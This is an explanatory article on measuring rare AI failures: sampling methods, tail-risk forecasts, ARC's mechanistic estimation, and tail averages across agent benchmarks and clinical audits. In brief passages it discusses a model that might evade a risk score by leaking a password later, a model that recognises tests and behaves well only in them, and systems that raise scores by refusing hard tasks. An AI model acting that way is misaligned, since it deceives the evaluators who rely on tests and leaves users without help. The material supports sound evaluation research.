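To keep a few answers from dominating the estimate, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' word probabilities and switch to the original model after the first part of the answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how much to steer and blend. With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

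The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The steered model must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, because the evaluator will probably miss any kind that steering doesn't make more common.

A low estimate for one request is weak evidence that the failure rate is low for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one of its rewordings. To get the overall failure rate, an evaluator has to average these estimates over requests drawn from the declared distribution.

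Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from an unsafe copy but don't reweight its answers. They mix its word scores with those of the original model in varying proportions and measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows, so they extend the line to 100% to estimate the original's compliance rate. They tested this on the model Qwen 3 4B with requests it had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

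The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri used a plain unsafe copy of the model for that comparison, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The experiment measures how well the method separates riskier requests from safer ones, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

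### Forecasting the worst request

An evaluator might test a thousand requests before release but want to know about the riskiest one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast that risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains and extends the method.

The forecast needs a risk score for how close each request came to causing a failure. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, the score is −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. The evaluator plots the ten highest scores against how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it.

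Suppose the sample has 999 requests. The highest score then stands for a one-in-1,000 request and the tenth highest for a one-in-100 request. If the tenth highest is −3.0 (p of about 2 in a billion) and the highest is −2.8 (about 7 in 100 million), the score rises by 0.2 each time requests become ten times rarer. Extending this trend by three more tenfold steps puts the one-in-a-million request at −2.2 (about 1 in 8,000). The evaluator has forecast a risk more than a thousand times higher than any in the sample without seeing a harmful answer.

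This method works if the line stays straight far beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of request that cause the highest risks. If the line bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the sample lacks one of those kinds of request, the forecast will be too low. Chance also adds error, and the usual way of plotting the points tends to make the forecast slightly too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. Their risk score used the probability that the model's reply starts with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

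They address this by changing the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large "deployment" set, use the sample to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. However, a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leaked password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

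In the main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary safety training cut it less than 6-fold. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method cut the error 14-fold, but simply training the agent to do well at the task cut it 15-fold. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts 3.2-fold.

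The model's training had included the rare attacks, though. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on new passwords and mazes, but only in kinds of task it had trained on. Their results show that training can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, which is less useful to an evaluator worried about unknown kinds. Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

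### Estimating a failure without finding one

Some failures may be impossible to trigger in a test. For example, a model might behave badly only when its input contains the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against people's intentions, proposes estimating the probability of such failures from the model's internal workings.

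The proposal starts with a catastrophe detector, a second network that outputs 1 if the model's answer would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The evaluator describes the inputs as a probability distribution and estimates, layer by layer, how activations would be distributed through the model and then the detector. The result at the final layer is the estimated probability that the detector outputs 1. For example, if the detector outputs 1 only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

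That figure assumes the features are independent. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) gives a similar example with three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Measuring them separately takes roughly a million samples, while waiting for all three at once would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

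The Alignment Research Center describes a simple network for which a layer-by-layer estimate is unavoidably wrong. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. They always match, so the output is always 1, but the estimate gives 0.5 because it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses. The Center also acknowledges in its proposal that nobody yet knows how to build a good enough catastrophe detector, and that its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

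The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports the first published experiments with new methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. The methods were tested on small models with one, two or four layers. They had to estimate how often random text would lead a model to choose a particular next word, when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. One of the new methods splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. It beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling.

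The center then adopted the narrower goal of matching or beating random sampling, and has reached it for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method tracks the average activation in each layer and how activations vary together, and corrects for distributions that aren't bell-shaped. On networks with four layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

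The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually find no cases. But the method gets worse as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

These results don't yet apply to any model that people use. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates patterns among the weights that the method isn't designed to track. The center hopes to record these patterns as they form and pass them to the estimator, but according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it doesn't yet have a non-trivial example of this that it fully understands. A public contest to improve the methods also starts from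 networks with random weights. Its second phase offers $100,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Failures of an unseen kind

In the forecasting example, the line predicted a 1-in-8,000 chance of a harmful answer to the one-in-a-million request. Now suppose that one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. The true chance for the one-in-a-million request is then 1. The sample of 999 requests has a 99% chance of not including the phrase, and nothing in the other requests' scores would reveal it. A more sophisticated curve would fail in the same way.

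The rule of three still applies here. If the model gave no harmful answers to the 999 requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. This is far above the true rate of about 0.001%, but it covers failures nobody has thought of, provided the requests are random draws from real use. An evaluator who publishes a forecast should report this limit alongside it, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the test and how much from the assumption that unseen failures resemble the observed near-misses.

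Random sampling is harder to guarantee when people or the model can tell a test from real use. Attackers may discover the phrase and send it thousands of times a day. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, so even three million clean trials would not put an upper bound on its failure rate after release. The Alignment Research Center's approach is meant to catch such a model, but the evaluator still has to supply a distribution of inputs that gives the dangerous ones some probability. If the model can anticipate an input that its testers can't, the estimate could still miss the failure.

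## What tail scores have shown about real systems

Few published evaluations of AI systems include a tail average. The most detailed results for language models come from ComtradeBench, a test of AI agents that Zhang and colleagues reported on in September 2026. The agent downloads trade records from a simulated web service, one page at a time, and submits a clean copy. Each of the five tasks adds a different problem: repeated records, a rejection for sending requests too quickly, a server error, records that move between pages, or both rejections and repeated records.

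The score, F1, combines what share of the correct records the agent submitted with what share of its submitted records were correct. An agent that submits 70% of the correct records and no incorrect ones scores 0.82. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each of five tasks. This gave each model 50 runs, so its tail average at α = 0.2 covers its worst ten.

| Model | Mean | Tail average (α = 0.2) | Worst case |
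|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.320 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean and the tail average put 24 of the 28 pairs among the eight models in the same order. Three other pairs tie on the tail average because both models score 0. Only GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 swap places. Claude Fable 5 leads in every column.

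### A reversal caused by one run

GPT-5 and Haiku differ by only 0.006 in their means but by 0.079 in their tail averages. The tail gap comes from the task with mixed faults, where GPT-5 scored 1 on six runs, 0.81 on three and 0 on one, while Haiku scored 0.82 on all ten. Someone who needs nearly complete data would still prefer GPT-5, which scored at least 0.9 on 72% of its 50 runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. That advantage disappears at lower thresholds. Each model scored at least 0.8 on 49 runs, and Haiku scored at least 0.5 on all 50, compared with 49 for GPT-5.

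Zhang and colleagues point out that reporting only the means would make the two models look equivalent. But the reversal depends entirely on GPT-5's single zero. If that run had scored 1, GPT-5's tail average would have been 0.801, just above Haiku's. Even if GPT-5 does fail one mixed-fault run in ten, a repeat of the test would have a 35% chance of containing no such failure. Ranking by task instead of by run also removes the reversal. With five tasks and α = 0.2, the tail is the single worst task, on which GPT-5 averages 0.806 and Haiku 0.799.

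The models also ran under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 for six of the eight. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 don't accept that setting, so they ran at their providers' defaults and could vary more from run to run. The result is a good reason to test GPT-5 further on mixed faults, but not to choose Haiku over it. If GPT-5's failure rate is about 10%, a hundred more runs of that task would measure it to within about six percentage points.

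### Why some scores were so low

GPT-4o's low tail average comes mostly from the task with repeated records, where it scored 1 on four runs and 0 on the other six. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues ran the task 30 more times and examined the transcripts. GPT-4o failed on 16 of the 30 runs.

In every one of those runs, GPT-4o first requested page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request, but its error message carried the same "retry" label as a temporary fault. In the 14 successful runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the 16 failures, it repeated the same request four to nine times, then submitted an empty file and correctly reported in the log that it could not fetch the data.

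The task was meant to test whether agents remove duplicates, and GPT-4o did that perfectly whenever it obtained the records. Its zeros reflect poor recovery from an error, and possibly a misleading error message. A developer might fix much of the problem by telling the model where the page numbers start. GPT-4o's mean of 0.4 on the task already showed that something was wrong, and the transcripts explained what it was, so the tail average wasn't needed to find this weakness.

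Llama and Qwen scored zero for another reason. Llama could fetch about 83% of the records when a fixed program handled the submission, but it submitted an empty file when it had to submit them itself. Qwen never made a valid submission. Their tail averages correctly measure performance on the whole job, but they don't measure how well either model handles faults.

In the original version of ComtradeBench, the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records for the model. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on the repeated-records task with this harness, all seven submitted identical files and scored a perfect 1. Their tail averages would also have been 1. A separate fault in the original scoring rule gave the correct records and a set of invented ones the same score, 0.987.

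Zhang and colleagues preregistered an experiment on whether faults that worsen during a run do more harm than a constant level of faults, and the result depended on the scoring rule. Under the original rule, GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower when the faults worsened, which was enough to confirm their hypothesis. When they scored the same runs on whether the records were correct, the difference disappeared.

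A score measures a model and its harness together. On 15 shopping tasks from *τ-bench*, changing only the harness lowered GPT-4o's mean score from 0.67 to 0.40. Some of that drop may be chance, because repeating one test exactly changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean by 0.13.

### Choosing a model for later data

The clearest case of a tail score leading to a better choice is the comparison of satellite-image models by Li and colleagues. The average loss favoured DenseNet IRM, while the tail loss favoured CLIP WiSE-FT. They calculated these losses on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, each showing one of 62 kinds of land use, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Their two-stage method ranked the images by predicted loss, using attributes such as location and cloud cover.

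| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 2.84 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet ERM | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.53 | 3.50 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet IRM | 0.59 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 2.94 | 0.31 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 3.55 | 0.31 |

Accuracy on the earlier images gives little reason to prefer any of the four models. Choosing by average loss would have meant picking the least accurate model on the later images, while choosing by tail loss would have meant picking CLIP WiSE-FT, which had the highest accuracy and lowest loss both overall and in Africa. The gap in loss was especially large in Africa, where CLIP WiSE-FT had a loss of 3.08 and the others had losses between 4.46 and 5.61.

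However, this is one successful prediction about four models, and other evidence supported the same prediction. CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, about 400 times as much data as the standard dataset used to train the other three. Earlier research had found it unusually robust to changes in the images, which is why Li and colleagues included it. They also adjusted its confidence, which may have reduced its tail loss. Comparing tail losses with later accuracy across dozens of models would provide much stronger evidence.

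On the Warfarin data, which cover 4,788 patients, the tail score didn't change the choice of model, because linear regression matched the more complex models in the tail as well as on average. It could have done worse in the tail, since it has far fewer parameters with which to fit small groups of patients. This result is as useful as one that changed the choice, because it lets a hospital use the model that is easiest to understand without obvious harm to the patients who are hardest to dose.

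All four models had much larger losses in the worst 5%, up to six times the average. The loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss means a typical error about 2.4 times as large.

The sixfold gap suggests that the models predict worse doses for some kinds of patient, because Li and colleagues ranked patients by the loss expected from their characteristics, which removes most of the effect of luck. If they had instead picked out the patients with the largest errors, a gap of this size would be unremarkable. Even if every patient were equally hard to predict and the errors followed a bell curve, the largest 5% of squared errors would average 5.6 times the overall mean.

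### Different winners in different languages

Some evaluations use people's preferences instead of graded answers. On the website LMArena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for the better one. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues analysed 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025 and grouped them by prompt language. They measured each model by its win rate against its toughest opponent. This rate can't exceed 50%, because they count the model itself as a possible opponent, and its win rate against itself is 50%.

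Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won when all the votes were pooled. It was compared with a mixture that picks one of four models at random for each prompt, with probabilities chosen to make the lowest win rate in any language as high as possible. The mixture uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for 36% of prompts, DeepSeek R1 for 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for 27% and Claude Opus 4 for 7%.

| Language of prompt | Share of votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mixture of four models |
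|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.5% | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 13.0% | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 9.5% | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 6.9% | 33.3% | 43.9% |

Khalaf and colleagues report the worst group rather than a tail average, but both lead to the same conclusion. At α = 0.2, the tail contains all of the Russian and Chinese votes and some of the Polish ones. The tail average is 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for the mixture, but the mixture's win rate among English speakers is 3.5 points lower than Gemini's.

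The small number of votes probably exaggerates the gap. The 23 models form 253 pairs, which average about 103 English votes each but only 14 Russian and 10 Chinese. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were exactly as good in Russian as each of its 22 rivals and had 14 votes against each, chance alone would still bring its lowest win rate, calculated as Khalaf and colleagues do, down to about 28% on average. This is almost exactly the figure they found. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall, so chance should explain less of the gap than this, but it could still explain a lot.

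There is also evidence that the gap isn't all noise. Khalaf and colleagues repeatedly designed mixtures using 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. Giving more protection to the worst-served languages still raised the lowest win rate, though it modestly lowered win rates for the best-served ones. They found the same pattern on another leaderboard, HUMAINE, when they grouped voters by ethnicity.

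Software can usually detect the language of a prompt, so an operator can choose a model to suit it instead of using a random mixture. Khalaf and colleagues looked for the best choice in each language separately. They found that it was OpenAI's o3 alone for Polish, a mixture mostly of Gemini 2.5 Pro for English, and a mixture of seven models for Russian. The Russian result is probably due to 3,530 votes being too few to tell the models apart reliably.

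### Accuracy and reliability over two years

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents have become more reliable as their mean scores have risen. None of their twelve measures is a tail average, but several capture weaknesses that a mean can hide. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web searches and files, and 26 tasks from the airline part of *τ-bench*.

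They ran each task five times, then tested the agents again with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs.
- Robustness: how much accuracy survives the changes to instructions, tools and data.
- Predictability: how well an agent's stated confidence matches whether it succeeded.

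Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents coped well with broken tools but did worse with reworded instructions. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would probably overestimate how much more dependable the newer agents are.

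The comparison has some weaknesses. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores had little room to rise. A gain of 0.1 in accuracy also isn't directly comparable with the same gain in reliability. Accuracy and reliability sometimes improved together. Models that reason before answering were generally better on both, and the most capable model from each company followed the rules best in the airline tasks.

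Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and recommend treating it as a hard constraint instead. Including it in the average would hide rare harm. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three parts and causes serious harm in 1% of runs, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth part of the average, the agent's overall score would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an otherwise identical agent that never causes harm.

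This is sensible, but the separate safety score is also a mean, and 0.99 still looks excellent. The tail average of the same runs would be 0.8 at α = 0.05 and 0 at α = 0.01. The airline test is also small for detecting rare harm. It has 26 tasks with five runs of each, so an agent that causes serious harm in 1% of runs has at least a 27% chance of causing none in the test.

### Did the tasks match real use?

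None of these studies took its tasks from a written declaration of how a particular system would be used. LMArena comes closest because its prompts are from real users, but people who visit a website to compare models may not ask for the same things as a bank's or an airline's customers. Khalaf and colleagues kept only the four most common languages, so their results leave out any less common language in which the models do even worse.

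ComtradeBench has an explicit distribution because a program generates the data and the five tasks count equally, but nobody measured how often real data services have the faults it tests. The four best models scored 1 on every run of three of the tasks, so their tails come entirely from the other two, moving records and mixed faults, which together make up 40% of the test. If each made up only 1% of a company's work, and the other three tasks the remaining 98%, GPT-5's tail average would be 0.983 and Haiku's 0.981, and the reversal between them would disappear.

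Zhang and colleagues also left out a sixth task, with 750 records, because agents could not submit them all within the limit on output length. The six models they tried on it all averaged below 0.13. The output limit is a fair reason to exclude the task, but the decision affects which model has the best tail average. With the sixth task included, Claude Fable 5 would still have a slightly higher mean than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.82 versus 0.81), but its tail average would be lower (0.17 versus 0.24).

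Li and colleagues had the best design for the satellite images, because they calculated the tail loss on one period and checked it against a later one. This shows whether a tail score helps when conditions change, which most evaluators can't learn from a single test. Their Warfarin results are less informative about future patients because they dropped patients with missing data, whose doses may be harder to predict.

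Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, both fixed sets of tasks, and they acknowledge that these cover only a narrow slice of what agents do. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Measured accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. Such errors would distort a tail average more than a mean, because a correct answer graded as wrong falls in the tail.

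## Checking the worst results and deciding whether a system passes

After calculating a tail average, an evaluator should first read the results behind it, because some of the worst scores may come from errors in the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 pass/fail questions and 2% of its answer keys are wrong. A perfect system is marked wrong on those 20 questions, so its mean is 0.98. At α = 0.05, its tail contains 20 zeros and 30 ones, which gives a tail average of 0.60. If 5% of the keys were wrong, the tail average would be 0.

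### Errors that collect in the tail

Error rates in current benchmarks are often far above 2%. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems, such as wrong answers or missing instructions, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. The agent raises some false alarms. On one benchmark, only 58% of its findings matched faults the maintainers had independently fixed, though some of the others were real faults the maintainers had missed. But even if half its findings were wrong, the error rate in mathematics would still be more than 5%, enough to fill a perfect system's tail at α = 0.05.

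Human audits give similar results. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is more than three times the 25 tasks that make up the worst 5% of the 500-task benchmark. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

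A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% are unsolvable. OpenAI also counts tasks as broken if their tests are too lenient, which may explain part of the difference. In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 63% of the apparent model errors it audited to flaws in the benchmarks.

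The clearest evidence that these flaws are concentrated among the lowest scores comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Whenever a test seemed to require something the task description didn't mention, they had an AI agent write a different fix that followed the description, then ran the test on it. Of the tasks a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the description of one task raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

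A system can also pass a broken task by reproducing an answer from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes. A high tail average on a public benchmark may therefore reflect memorization.

Checking only the failures would make the system look too good, because graders also pass wrong answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the distinct solutions that passed the tests were wrong. Suppose a system fails 40 of 1,000 tasks, so its tail average at α = 0.05 is 0.2. The evaluator rechecks the 40 failures and finds that 20 were correct, which raises the tail average to 0.6. They then recheck a random 96 of the 960 passes and find two that should have failed. This suggests about 20 undetected failures among the 960 passes, which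 brings the estimate back to 0.2.

The evaluator should repair a broken task if possible, since deleting it changes the distribution. A request that leaves out important details still belongs in the test, because real users leave them out too and a good agent might ask for them. The problem in that case is a grader that accepts only one interpretation. If a task can't be repaired, the evaluator can replace it with a sound one of the same kind. The evaluator should then rescore every system on the corrected set.

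### Telling a hard task from a weak system

Some low scores will remain after these corrections because the tasks are hard for anyone. A hotel chain could check for this by comparing its AI agent with its staff on the same requests.

| Kind of request | Share | Staff | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing disputes | 5% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Group bookings | 5% | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
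| Everything else | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

At α = 0.05, both tails consist entirely of billing disputes and both average 0.40. A developer who looked only at the agent's tail would work on these disputes, which people handle no better. A paired tail average subtracts the reference's score from the system's on each task, then averages the worst 5% of the differences. Here that average is −0.40, and it comes entirely from group bookings, which the agent handles worse than people do.

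Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, use a paired tail average to select programs that language models write for jobs such as assigning work to servers. They prove that if this average is above 0, the new program beats the old one on average and also comes closer to the best possible score in its worst cases. The evaluator can apply this test without knowing the best possible score. The first part holds because a mean is never lower than the average of the lowest values. The second holds because the new program's distance from the best possible score is the old program's distance minus the new program's gain in score. Since expected shortfall is subadditive, the average of the worst distances must shrink by at least the paired tail average.

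The paired tail average can't be above 0 if the reference already has the best possible score on at least a share α of tasks, because no system can beat it on those tasks. Karimi and colleagues excluded a scheduling problem for this reason, after finding that the standard method was already optimal in at least 35.5% of cases. Most AI tests would have the same problem at α = 0.05, since a reasonable reference gets full marks on many tasks. An evaluator can instead allow a small shortfall, such as by requiring a paired tail average of at least −0.1.

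Chance affects paired scores even more than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent fails one run in ten on every task, and the evaluator compares it with an identical copy, running each once per task. The copy will fail and the original will pass on about 9% of tasks, so the paired tail average at α = 0.1 will be about −0.9. Averaging several runs of each system before subtracting reduces this error.

The choice of measure can also change which group looks worst. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on the records of 212,140 hospital patients to predict outcomes including death in hospital. The death rate was 0.6% among patients aged 30–44 and 4.1% among those aged 75–89. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have an average loss of 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17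 for the older one, because its average loss is lower when deaths are rarer.

In the study, the groups' losses mostly followed their death rates and were almost unrelated to how well the model ranked patients by risk. It ranked the oldest patients and those aged 18–29 equally poorly, although few of the younger patients died. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the worst case is hard to define when the best achievable result differs between groups. One of their remedies subtracts the part of the loss that comes from the death rate alone, which in effect measures each group against its own reference.

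In tests, training methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better, with few exceptions, than ordinary training on all the patients. A low tail score therefore doesn't prove that a better system was available, and the remedy may be more data about patients in that group.

### A rule for passing

An evaluator who has checked the tail can compare it with a required level. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a rule for doing this. It is part of READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a framework that the company Scale AI published in September 2026. For a tail-risk test, the steps are:

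1. Before seeing the final results, fix the loss, the tail fraction, the highest acceptable tail loss (the tolerance) and the confidence level.
2. Make all design choices on one set of cases, then freeze the system and test it on others.
3. Calculate the tail loss and its upper confidence limit.
4. Pass the system only if the upper limit is within the tolerance.

If the tail contains too few cases to calculate a precise limit, the verdict is "insufficient evidence" and the tolerance stays the same. READY calculates the limit by resampling, which can't account for kinds of failure missing from the test.

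For scores, the unfavourable limit is the lower one. The airline's agent had an estimated tail average of 0.725 at α = 0.2, with a standard error of 0.048 from 200 requests, so the one-sided 95% limits are about 0.65 and 0.80. The agent passes if the airline requires 0.6, and clearly fails if the airline requires 0.85. If the airline requires 0.7, the evidence is insufficient, because the estimate is high enough but the lower limit isn't. If the true value is 0.725, the airline would need to test about 4,500 requests for the agent to have an 80% chance of passing at 0.7.

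This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has a reason to keep retesting until the system passes. A system whose true tail average is exactly at the required level has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. READY therefore requires new held-out cases after any change made after seeing the results. The evaluator should also publish the number of failed attempts, since new cases alone don't prevent a lucky pass.

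### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues didn't use READY's optional tail-risk test in their case study, which tested mean reliability. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

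Half of the cases were used to set each system's threshold, and the other half were used for the final test. To pass, the system and clinicians together had to get at least 76% of cases right, with 95% confidence. No clinicians took part, so the calculation used an assumed accuracy of 90% for their cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to clinicians | Combined accuracy | Lower limit | Meets 76%? |
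|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. GLM-5.2's estimate was above the target, but its lower limit was not. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and in the first half of the data it met the target only when every case went to a clinician.

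Whether a system passes depends heavily on how accurate we assume clinicians are on the cases it passes to them. Sonnet 5 would still pass if clinicians got only 68% of these cases right, while GPT-5.4 would pass only if they got about 81% right. These cases are probably harder than average, because the systems were unsure about them.

With this pass/fail scoring, every system's tail average at α = 0.05 would be 0, because 10% of the cases would be wrong even with full review. A hospital that wanted a tail test would first need a loss that distinguishes a missed kidney injury from a harmless mistake.

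### What human review does to the tail

Sending doubtful cases to people can improve the mean without improving the tail. Suppose the airline's staff score 0.8 on disruptions and the agent scores 0.5. Disruptions make up 10% of the airline's 100,000 monthly requests, and each costs €5 when staff handle it.

| Disruptions sent to staff | Monthly cost | Mean | Tail average (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
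| None | €0 | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Half | €25,000 | 0.920 | 0.50 |
| 80% | €40,000 | 0.929 | 0.68 |
| All | €50,000 | 0.935 | 0.80 |

The first €25,000 spent on review has no effect on the tail average, because the disruptions left with the agent still fill the worst 5%. The next €15,000 raises it by 0.18. An airline that tried only a small amount of review might wrongly conclude that review doesn't work.

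The table also assumes that the agent recognises disruptions perfectly. In the clinical study, a correct verdict came with higher confidence than an incorrect one only 56–71% of the time, depending on the system (chance would give 50%). The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was still wrong on about 16% of the cases it kept. With signals this weak, removing the failures from a 5% tail would mean sending people a large share of the work the system could have done correctly.

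### Refusing hard tasks

A system can also raise its tail average by refusing tasks that are difficult for it. Dropping refused tasks from the test has the same effect as the developer declaring them out of scope. If every refusal scores 0, the scoring never rewards refusal, even when a wrong answer would be dangerous.

It is better to score a refusal by what happens to the user next. If the airline's agent hands a stranded passenger to staff within minutes, the refusal might deserve 0.7, more than the 0.5 the agent would have scored by trying. A refusal that leaves the passenger with no help might deserve 0. Some answers that look like refusals are correct. In 150 of the 750 clinical cases, the right verdict was that the question could not be settled, and Chatrath and colleagues counted that verdict as a success.

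If refusals score 0.7, a system that refuses everything has a tail average of 0.7 and would pass a requirement of 0.65. The evaluator should also require a mean well above 0.7 and report how often the system refuses. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses a related comparison to measure how useful a system's confidence is for deciding when to act. A result below zero means never acting would have been better.

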